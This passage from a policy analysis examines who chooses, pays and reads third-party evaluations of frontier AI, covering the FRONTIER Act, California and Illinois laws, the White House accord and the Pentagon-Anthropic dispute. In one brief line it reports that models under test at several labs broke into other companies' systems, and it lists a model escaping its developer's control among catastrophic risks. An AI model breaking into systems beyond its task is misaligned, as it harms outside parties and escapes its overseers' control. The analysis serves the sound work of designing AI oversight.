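Epoch AI, a research group, has taken money from a developer more directly. Its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 mathematics problems for a test of how well models reason. OpenAI owns the problems and has access to the questions and answers, apart from 50 that Epoch held back. FrontierMath tests ability, not safety, but it shows that a developer can buy ownership of a test and access to most of its answers. A company that holds the answers could train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and outsiders can rule this out only by checking the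 model's score on the questions the company has not seen.

Epoch AI's published partnership policy is to charge at least what industry consultants charge, so that it does not subsidise the companies it works with, and to disclose any sponsorship. Epoch also says that it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares, which would give it a stake in the industry's success even though it is open about its finances.

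Some evaluators have proposed rules for themselves. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes minimum conditions that the AI Evaluator Forum put forward in 2025. The conditions cover access to models, pay that depends on the outcome, and when an evaluator should withdraw because of a conflict of interest. American legislators have since taken up all three.

### Governments that test without charging

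The American government's own evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It has agreements with five developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2024, when CAISI was called the AI Safety Institute. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the government had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to fit its new priorities.

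There is no public sign that CAISI and the developers pay each other for evaluations, and NIST's announcement mentions no fee. CAISI pays its own staff, and the developer lends it the model, often with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see its full capabilities. The tests help the developer find faults in its product and show the government what it can do. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

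This exchange is not a purchase, so the government has no costs to reimburse or overrun to share, and the faults of cost-plus contracts hardly arise. Unlike a private evaluator's staff, CAISI's staff do not need a developer's next contract to keep their jobs. But CAISI does need access to the developer's next model, which the developer provides voluntarily. It is also industry's main government contact for testing and best practice, which gives it another reason to stay on good terms with developers.

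In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order encouraging developers to give the government more time with new models. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order suggests giving the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before release. Earlier drafts had suggested 90. The government did not publish the framework for carrying out the order. In September a group of advocacy organisations asked the president to release it in their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which objects to a confidential process for reviewing frontier models. While the terms are secret, outsiders cannot tell who pays for these reviews or what happens after a bad result.

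Taxpayers also pay for testing at Britain's AI Security Institute, which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its forerunner began in 2023 with £100 million of public money. The institute's civil servants and contractors test models that developers give them access to.

In July 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which oversees the most capable models under the EU's AI Act, invited outside contractors to bid for technical work worth about €9.08 million. Five of the six lots covered particular dangers, such as cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, and the sixth covered software for testing AI agents. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a paper from Oxford, calls this kind of arrangement a collaboration between government and contractor, and distinguishes it from government doing the work itself, paying for it through grants or leaving it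 to the AI companies.

The European tender is the current arrangement most like a government buying evaluation as it buys weapons. A public body specifies the work, picks a supplier and pays for information about somebody else's product. The sums are tiny by defence standards. The credits alone for METR's inquiry into OpenAI would have used about 4 per cent of the whole European budget.

European rules also push developers to pay for outside evaluation themselves. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that third-party evaluations appear in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. So in the EU, the Commission buys help with its own oversight and developers buy evaluations of their own products.

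### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety at the White House: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, did not sign. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company is to watch for risks, set up controls and bring in outsiders to assess whether the controls work. A committee of independent directors then reviews the findings and the company's response.

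The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force in early December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

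Oddly, the auditor is due a month before the standards it is supposed to check. There may be a practical reason, since an auditor can point out gaps in a draft. But an auditor that helps write the standards will later judge its own work, and a company that writes them with a particular auditor in mind can make them easy to meet. The Army's augmented-reality headset went for years without a pass mark, and the accord lets each company set its own pass mark.

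The signatories choose and pay their auditors, so the accord is an inspected-party-pays arrangement. Avani Desai, the head of the audit firm Schellman, points out that it does not define who is qualified to assess, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could both keep the promise with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that had helped to design its controls, or agree a scope so narrow that it excluded the main risks. Schellman sells this kind of assurance and would gain from rules that favoured accredited firms, but the accord does lack these definitions.

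Basu (2026), in the Axios report *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, was blunter about the terms, summing them up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". He was describing the whole White House event, which also promoted the rapid building of data centres. The president does plan a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). If that board compared the six audits, it would provide some of the checking that the accord lacks.

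### The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a bipartisan bill that six members of the House introduced on 23 July 2026. It would create two separate inspections and put a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge of the system.

The simpler inspection is a yearly audit. It would apply to any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, over the past three years, has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The company would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire a third party every year to check whether it had followed that framework. A catastrophic risk is the risk that the company's model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain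 kinds, such as the model helping to make a weapon or escaping the developer's control.

The bill lets the developer pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the audit's results. The developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. An auditor that owned shares in OpenAI, for example, could not audit OpenAI. The bill does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether this rule would also exclude an auditor that held the shares through a broad investment fund.

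These rules prevent the crudest kind of corruption, a bonus for a clean report. The bigger temptation remains, because a developer that dislikes an honest report can pay for it in full and hire someone else next year. V in the earlier model is therefore unchanged.

The auditor would be entitled to access all the materials, staff and systems it reasonably needs, but the developer could insist that it work on the premises and could restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor would give its report to the developer, which would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The bill is not entirely consistent about what officials would receive. One clause requires the developer to send them the redacted version, while another requires that the Under Secretary get an unredacted copy of anything the developer redacts before publishing.

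### A licensed inspector for the largest developers

A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years would have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by the Under Secretary, in addition to undergoing the yearly audit. The IVO assesses whether the developer's framework and safeguards are good enough, while the auditor checks whether the developer kept to its framework.

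The IVO would decide how often to report, but would have to do so at least every six months. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not read a bad report first and hold it back. The developer would then have 14 days to tell the IVO how it will respond, and the IVO would have seven days to say whether that response is adequate. Within 30 days of the original report, the developer would have to send officials its own account, including the IVO's opinion, and publish a redacted version of the report.

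If the IVO finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model.

The IVO's standard would be hard to apply. A developer passes if its safeguards ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the likelihood and size of both. Suppose a model is expected to bring $200 billion in benefits and has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $100 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. If the chance is 3 per cent, the expected loss is $300 billion and it fails. No existing test can distinguish a 1 per cent chance from a 3 per cent chance for an event that has never happened. A developer could also pass by persuading its inspector that the benefits were larger.

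The bill leaves much about payment open. The developer "shall retain" an IVO, which normally means choosing and paying it. But the bill bans pay that depends on results only in its section on yearly audits. For IVOs, the Under Secretary would have to write rules on conflicts of interest and disclosure of income sources within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Those rules could repeat the ban or go further. The section on IVOs does not itself stop a developer from replacing one whose reports it dislikes.

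### Losing a licence

The threat of losing its licence would put the strongest pressure on an IVO. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence after finding that a model the IVO had verified did not meet the standard, unless the IVO showed that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to carry it out. An IVO could also lose its licence if it stopped being independent of the industry or its methods became obsolete.

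This would help more if the failure were likely to be noticed. In the earlier example, an auditor gained 35 from a false pass. If the chance of being caught is 2 per cent, the penalty must exceed 1,750 to keep the auditor honest, but at 20 per cent it need only exceed 175. Losing a licence is a heavy penalty because the auditor loses every client, but it does little to deter an auditor that expects nobody to check.

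The bill would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. But every auditor in the Gujarat experiment knew that a random re-check might come, whereas the Under Secretary could go years without ordering one. The re-check might also be done by another IVO, which would be selling its services to the same few developers.

Under the licence rule, an IVO can lose its licence for missing a failure but not for raising a false alarm, so it has an incentive to recommend a remedy for every problem it can think of. But the developer can choose a different inspector, which gives the IVO a reason to recommend fewer remedies. These incentives could balance out, but there is no reason to expect them to do so in the cases that matter.

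Revoking a licence would also become harder if only two or three IVOs existed, because their clients would then have no legal way to be inspected. The sponsors seem to have anticipated this, since the bill requires the Government Accountability Office to report each year on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are. The largest developers would have a year to hire an IVO after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with room for clients. If the bill became law at the start of 2027 and the first licence came at the end of that year, the first report might not arrive until the middle of 2029.

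### Who could sue the inspector

Auditors of company accounts worry about lawsuits as well as regulators. The FRONTIER Act would remove most of the worry about lawsuits for an IVO. If an IVO held a licence when it assessed a model, nobody could sue it for losses from a catastrophe the model later caused, except for death or serious physical injury resulting from wilful misconduct.

This exception is very narrow. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from the law that protects makers of emergency vaccines and drugs. The injured person would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, and could not demand the IVO's documents until the court had dealt with a request to dismiss the case. An IVO that had followed its legal obligations and official guidance could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. Careless work would never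 qualify, and deliberate dishonesty would not qualify if it led only to financial loss, even though the bill elsewhere counts $1 billion of property damage as a catastrophe.

There is a serious case for protecting IVOs from liability. A catastrophe might cost many billions of dollars, while an IVO might earn a few million from each client, so without protection few sensible firms would apply for a licence or find an insurer. The drawback is that the risk of losing its licence then becomes nearly the only incentive for an IVO to be careful, and one official decides whether to revoke it.

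LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows no action on the bill since the day it was introduced, when it was referred to the House committees on energy and commerce and on science. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### California's voluntary scheme

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 into law on 9 September 2026, and the Secretary of State entered it in the statutes as Chapter 179 the same day, according to the legislative record in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Published accounts disagree about whether the bill became law, perhaps partly because it changed so many times along the way.

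An earlier version of the bill would have had the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer could have used a certificate as a defence if its model hurt someone. Legislators later weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut. Both versions would have made a certificate very valuable, giving developers a strong reason to look for an easy certifier. Under the final law, an audit is relevant to such a case but does not settle it.

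The law instead requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for deciding which auditors qualify as IVOs. An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but the payment may not depend on the results, and the IVO must reach its conclusions free of the company's control. The state must say publicly that none of this is an endorsement of any AI system.

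The law does not require developers to hire an IVO or to publish an assessment. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, confirms that it created a voluntary framework, which takes effect on 1 January. An IVO must send the state a yearly report on its methods and funding, but the report does not cover its findings about particular clients. A developer could therefore commission assessments from several IVOs and publish only the most favourable, as issuers of complicated securities could do with credit ratings. The agency could close this gap when it writes its criteria.

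Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. It sets up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may do certain audits, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). These audits assess the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, which is narrower than testing what a model can do. Judging by CalMatters' summary of the bill, AB 1405 addresses personal conflicts of interest more than SB 813 does. An auditor may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, and may not punish an employee who blows the whistle. Auditors who break the rules can be removed from the register.

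OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they would add Californian standards before national and international standards were settled. OpenAI's support is weak evidence of the laws' quality. A company may favour inspection because it expects to pass, or because a voluntary scheme is less burdensome than a compulsory one, though OpenAI also called for compulsory national requirements.

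### Illinois and Anthropic's draft

Illinois has gone further than California. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, and StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that it requires yearly independent audits of major frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits do not begin until 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

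The wording is close to that of the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit requirement. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* quotes the requirement that a large developer "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of its compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks, so the developer hires the auditor. The audit checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework, and a developer with a weak framework could pass. Only the FRONTIER Act's licensed IVO would have a clear duty to say that the framework was inadequate.

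In October 2026 Politico published another federal proposal, a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The Next Web described the reaction in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence. The government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce act without first going to court. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic said it would rewrite this part, which it called "not precise enough".

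Not requiring licences would make it easier for new evaluators to start work, which matters because there are so few. It would also remove the heaviest penalty in the FRONTIER Act, the loss of a licence. Anthropic would be one of the companies inspected, so it had an interest in whether evaluators need licences, but the shortage it points out is real.

### Who chooses, who pays and who reads the report

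The table covers only evaluation, not the separate military contracts under which the government buys AI from the same developers. Where a rule requires a developer to retain or hire an inspector but does not mention the fee, the table lists the developer as the assumed payer.

| Arrangement | Status in early December 2026 | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
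| Developer's own tests | In use | Developer | Developer | Developer; the public sees what the system card includes |
| METR's evaluations | In use, voluntary | METR and the developer, by agreement | Donors, with free credits from developers | METR and the developer; the public if METR publishes |
| CAISI and the UK institute | In use, voluntary | Government, with the developer's consent | Taxpayers; the developer lends the model | Government and the developer |
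| EU AI Office tender | Bids invited in July 2025 | European Commission | EU taxpayers | European Commission |
| White House accord | Signed; auditors due by 31 December 2026 | Developer | Developer | Developer and a committee of its board |
| California SB 813 | Law; criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Developer, if it wants an assessment | Developer, at market rates | Developer, which need not publish it |
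| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits begin in 2028 | Developer | Developer | Developer, as the auditor's client |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | In House committees | Developer | Developer, but never by result | Developer first, then officials and the public with redactions |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed IVO | In House committees | Developer, from those with a licence | Developer, under rules still to be written | Government and developer together, then the public with redactions |

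## Does the government stand to AI developers as it stood to arms makers?

The Pentagon buys AI from some of the companies whose models public evaluators test. As a customer, it has less leverage over them than over the firms that build its aircraft, because frontier developers earn nearly all their money elsewhere. But the government has other ways to put pressure on them, as a dispute with Anthropic showed in 2026, and it is nearly the only buyer of one kind of evaluation.

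### How much the Pentagon's money matters

In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $800 million in total to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop military uses of their general-purpose models. Toh and Gledhill call AI contracting a "sliver" of military spending, though a fast-growing one. Anthropic's agreement, from July 2025, was worth up to $200 million over two years, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

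*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $200 million every 26 hours. Figures from Sacra, an investment research firm, imply revenue of about $35 billion over the year to the end of September. If the Pentagon spent the full $200 million evenly over the two years, its annual spending would equal about 0.3 per cent of that revenue. Even if Anthropic had received all four companies' money in a single year, the share would have been about 2.3 per cent.

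Lockheed Martin, by contrast, made 73 per cent of its $71 billion in sales in 2024 to the American government and 1 per cent to American commercial customers, according to its annual report. Nearly all the rest were sales abroad, including arms sales to foreign governments.

The comparison understates Anthropic's government business, because the company also sells to civilian agencies and reaches the military through other contractors. Still, Sacra reports that no customer accounted for more than 10 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

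Some AI suppliers depend much more on government. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces, earned about 55 per cent of its 2024 revenue from governments, and the Army plans to buy up to $10 billion of its software. SpaceX, which owns xAI, launches military satellites and carries NASA's astronauts, so it has far more federal business to protect than Anthropic does.

### The fee and the release date

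For a developer with this much commercial revenue, the fee for an evaluation is trivial compared with the value of releasing the model. Suppose the government pays a developer to test its own model under a cost-plus contract, with an estimated cost of $10 million and a 7 per cent fee. The developer earns $700,000. If thorough testing delays the release by a month, and the delay costs the developer 5 per cent of a month's revenue, it loses $280 million at Anthropic's third-quarter rate, or 400 times the fee. The 5 per cent is invented, but even a loss of 0.02 per cent of a month's revenue would exceed the fee.

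An arms maker that "buys in" bids below cost and counts on later government orders to recover its loss. A frontier developer could test its model for free, because it makes its money by selling the model to everyone else. The government could therefore infer very little about the developer's motives from a low bid. Nor could it get a franker report by paying a bigger fee, since doubling the fee would add only $700,000 to the developer's incentive to be frank, against a $280 million incentive not to be.

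Outside evaluators are much smaller than developers, and a $10 million contract could be most of a year's income for one of them. If the government has monopsony power in this field, it more likely has it over evaluators than over developers.

### The dispute over Claude

The Pentagon tested its bargaining power in 2026 by trying to make Anthropic change its terms. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. The policy governing the military's use of Claude prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI could kill without a human decision.

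In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Pentagon held that a private company should have no veto over lawful military operations.

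On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. He also told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns.

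Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do commercial business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a risk under two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the appeals court in Washington. The company had to challenge the designations in separate courts, which disagreed.

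In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. She found that Anthropic could not see, alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it, and that the Pentagon tested each new model before using it. She also cited an email that Emil Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after Hegseth designated Anthropic a security risk. Michael, the official who had written the case for the designation, told Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin struck down one designation and blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to military contractors.

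The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the Pentagon's decision reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. The majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that an "overly constrained" model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, had argued similarly against Lin's decision. He wrote that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that it creates uncertainty for the military if it supplies critical technology and keeps control over lawful uses.

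On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argued that the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case. He noted that the court had reversed rulings favouring the executive in major cases three times since 2018.

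### What kind of power the government used

A sole buyer's usual threat is to stop buying, but this threat did not change Anthropic's position. The company put a $200 million agreement at risk and offered to help the government leave. An arms maker that did the same would have risked most of its sales.

The government then took measures that no ordinary customer can take. The US District Court for the Northern District of California called them an exercise of "sovereign power, not contractual power", partly because the government was telling other companies whom they could trade with. Anthropic feared that the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", much more than the $100 million a year that its Pentagon agreement could bring in.

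It is hard to know whether this pressure would have worked if it had lasted. Lin suspended the measures before her court within a month, and the Justice Department had already narrowed them. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the Justice Department told her court military contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 per cent in the third quarter, and the company was still defending its position in September. But a smaller developer, or one without an injunction, might have given in.

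The Pentagon was also less locked in than the buyer of a new bomber. Fortune (2026) reports that in June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models and would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider". It had evidently depended heavily on one supplier, but by its own account it ended most of that dependence in under four months. The remaining third may be harder to move. Lock-in could also return, since the military buys a growing number of AI capabilities without competition, according to Toh and Gledhill. Spending on "other transactions", flexible agreements that can turn a prototype into a production contract without full competition, rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024.

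In this dispute Anthropic told the Pentagon that its product was not reliable enough for a particular job, whereas military contractors are usually said to promise too much. The Pentagon wanted the restriction on that use removed anyway. A company that depended on the Pentagon for most of its sales would have found it much harder to give such a warning.

The same independence makes developers harder to inspect, because a company that can refuse the Pentagon can also refuse CAISI, which relies on voluntary access. The dispute may also have made developers more reluctant to share embarrassing test results with officials. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment without any prior findings or process.

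### Classified tests

The government comes much closer to being the only buyer when the tests are secret. To test whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, an evaluator has to know which of the model's answers are right, and much of that knowledge is classified. A private customer cannot simply order such a test. An evaluator that specialises in this work has the American government as its main customer and cannot publish its best results to attract others.

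The market also has few possible sellers, because evaluators need cleared staff and secure premises. Anthropic's clearance to support classified projects took 18 months of vetting. If a new evaluator faced a similar wait, it could not compete for a contract that officials wanted to award within a year. The market would then have one buyer and one or two sellers, like the market for bombers.

Private contractors run the government's nuclear weapons laboratories, largely under cost-plus contracts, which reimburse their costs and add a fee. If the staff of these laboratories test an AI model, the government will probably pay for the work in the same way. The contractor might then give a low estimate to win the work, and officials would have trouble replacing the contractor. Officials could also have trouble judging whether a long series of tests was necessary, and outsiders could not see the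 tests.

The buyer may also have conflicting interests. Trump's executive order of June 2026 gave the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) power to decide which models the government's voluntary reviews cover. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the benchmarks behind this decision may be classified. According to news reports cited in Lin's ruling, the NSA itself began deploying Mythos, a new Anthropic model, in April. An agency that wants to use a model has a reason to want it to pass quickly. The armed services had a similar conflict before 1983 because they supervised the tests of weapons they wanted to buy.

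Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argues that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, where people can see and question it. Such openness would be difficult for tests of AI models' nuclear knowledge, because publishing the questions and correct answers could help the people the tests are meant to stop. But officials could publish who did the testing, what it cost and whether a second team repeated it.

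Political disputes can also interrupt this work. After a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons led to Trump's ban, the National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders to Anthropic. The agency oversees the weapons laboratories and knows more about nuclear weapons than any other agency.

### Who bears the loss

When a weapon costs more than expected, the contract largely determines how the government and the firm divide the bill. But a missed hazard in an AI model can hurt people who have no contract with the government or the developer. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models under test had broken into other companies' systems, as Nolan and Freedman and Hadfield (2026) recount in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*.

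The formula for contract payments does not include such harm. The harm affects the contractor's calculation mainly through r, the chance that a court will make the contractor pay for it.

Suppose another $1 million of testing would find a fault that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $500 million of harm. The expected harm is $5 million, so the test is worth doing. If the contractor would bear 50 per cent of the harm, it expects to lose $2.5 million by skipping the test, so it has a reason to pay for it. If it would bear 10 per cent, it expects to lose only $500,000 and is better off skipping the test.

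Lawsuits put even less pressure on a small evaluator, because it cannot pay more than it has. An evaluator with $5 million in assets and no insurance would expect to lose only $50,000 by skipping the test, even if a court was certain to hold it liable. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz, so it could pay a very large judgment. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives a rich developer more reason to be careful than it gives the small evaluator that the developer hires.

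American law can protect military contractors from such claims either by moving the loss to taxpayers or by leaving it with the victims.

| Legal position | Who bears the $500 million |
|---|---|
| The victims sue and win | The contractor and its insurers, as far as they can pay |
| The government has indemnified the contractor | Taxpayers, for whatever the contractor's insurance does not cover |
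| The contractor defence succeeds | The victims, unless they can recover from someone else |

### Public Law 85-804

Congress passed Public Law 85-804 in 1958. It lets the president authorise agencies involved in national defence to make or change contracts outside the usual rules, if doing so would help the country's defence. The Pentagon used this law in 1971 to rescue Lockheed from its fixed-price contract for the C-5A.

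Under a presidential order that carries out the law, an agency can also promise to indemnify a contractor for its losses, including claims by outsiders for death, injury or property damage. The promise covers only uninsured losses from risks that the contract defines as "unusually hazardous or nuclear". It still applies if the contractor was careless, but not if its senior managers acted in bad faith or caused the harm through wilful misconduct. The Army used this power in 1998 to indemnify the manufacturer of its anthrax vaccine.

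A classified test of whether a model could help design a weapon might well qualify for indemnity, if senior officials accepted that the risk was unusually hazardous. The Department of Commerce, to which CAISI belongs, can offer indemnity, but CAISI's tests would be a harder case because the law works through contracts and CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary and apparently unpaid. Indemnity for a government test would not normally cover a developer's later commercial release of the same model.

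Indemnity protects a contractor from the cost of accidents much as a cost-plus contract protects it from rising costs, and weakens its incentives in a similar way. In the example above, an indemnified evaluator would have no financial reason to pay for the extra $1 million test, so officials would have to require the test and check that the evaluator did it. But without indemnity, a small evaluator might turn down the most dangerous work, leaving nobody outside the developer to test for the hazard.

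### The government contractor defence

The other form of protection comes from the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, survived a crash off the Virginia coast but drowned because he could not get out. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing among other things that the escape hatch opened outwards and so would not open against the water pressure. A jury awarded $725,000, but an appeals court overturned the award.

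The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a supplier of military equipment is not liable for a design defect if three conditions are met. The government must have approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment must have conformed to them, and the supplier must have warned the government of any dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not. Without the last condition, suppliers would have a reason to conceal risks. The majority reasoned that people should not be able to challenge the government's choice of design by suing its contractors, who would pass the cost back to the government. Justice Brennan dissented, saying that contractors had long campaigned for such a defence and Congress had not granted it.

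Most frontier models would not easily meet the first condition, because developers train them for the general market and the government does not approve precise specifications for their behaviour. The majority in *Boyle* gave the example of an official who orders standard helicopters by model number. If the hatches happen to open outwards, the government has not chosen that feature, so the supplier would not be protected. The same reasoning would probably apply to an agency that bought access to a standard version of Claude or GPT.

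An evaluator that ran exactly the tests an agency had specified would have a better argument, since some lower courts have extended the defence from equipment to services. If the tests missed a hazard because the agency had left it out, the evaluator could say that the omission was the government's choice. Its argument would be weaker if the agency had only asked it to find out whether the model was dangerous, as an agency that did not know what to look for probably would. The FRONTIER Act would remove most of this uncertainty for licensed IVOs by writing their immunity into law.

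The Pentagon's demands on Anthropic suggest how a developer might qualify. Suppose a developer warns officials in writing that its model is not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and the officials order a version without a particular safeguard. If the model then kills the wrong people, the developer could argue that the government chose the feature that caused the deaths and knew the danger. The warning would be part of its defence, and the families of the dead might have nobody they could successfully sue.

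## How would each form of contract distort an AI evaluation?

The choice between a fixed-price and a cost-plus contract mainly affects how much work an AI evaluator does. The content of its report depends more on who might hire the evaluator next or, when a developer tests its own model, on how much money the release will bring in.

### Stopping early or billing for more

Suppose an agency hires an outside evaluator to find out whether a new model could carry out a serious cyberattack. Running familiar benchmarks with a standard set-up costs $400,000. Thorough elicitation, in which engineers build the model better tools, give it more time and let it attempt each task repeatedly, costs another $500,000. At a fixed price of $1 million, the evaluator keeps $600,000 if it stops after the benchmarks and only $100,000 if it does both. The agency gets a report either way and may not be able to tell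 whether the evaluator did the elicitation.

Cutting corners also biases tests for dangerous abilities towards a pass, because a low score is a pass and weak elicitation lowers the score. A cheap evaluation is therefore more likely to pass a dangerous model than to fail a harmless one, even if the evaluator isn't trying to please anyone.

Under a cost-plus contract with a fee of $70,000, the evaluator earns $70,000 whether it stops or carries on, so it no longer has a reason to stop early. It may have a reason to carry on too long, because extra work can keep staff employed and help cover overheads, as it did for arms contractors. If the contract instead pays by the hour, with some profit in each hour, extra work directly increases the evaluator's profit.

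Some of that extra work would be gold-plating, in the form of costly tests that could not change the decision. Let p be the chance that a test changes what officials do, G the benefit when it does, and K the cost of the test. The test is worth buying if

pG > K

A $200,000 test is worth more than it costs if it has a 2 per cent chance of preventing $50 million of harm, which makes its average value $1 million. The same test is worth nothing if the model has already failed and officials have ordered the strictest safeguards, or if they intend to approve it whatever the test finds.

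The same reasoning gives a prediction for each way of paying.

| Who pays whom | At a fixed price | Under cost-plus | Pressure that remains under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government pays the developer to test itself | Developer saves money by testing less | Developer bills for staff it would have employed anyway | Revenue from releasing the model |
| Government pays an outside evaluator | Little elicitation, familiar benchmarks, an early stop | Long lists of tests and slow completion | Need for the developer's access and the agency's next contract |
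| Developer pays an outside evaluator | The same shortcuts, with a client who has little reason to complain | Some padding, limited by a client who watches the bill | Fear of losing the client |

A developer spends its own money, so it would probably resist needless tests more than an agency would. But it might pay for tests that its model is sure to pass, because many passes make a report more reassuring. An evaluator working for the government might instead overstate risks, since a worrying result could help justify a follow-up contract. Nobody appears to have measured either tendency.

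### Why economists sometimes prefer cost-plus

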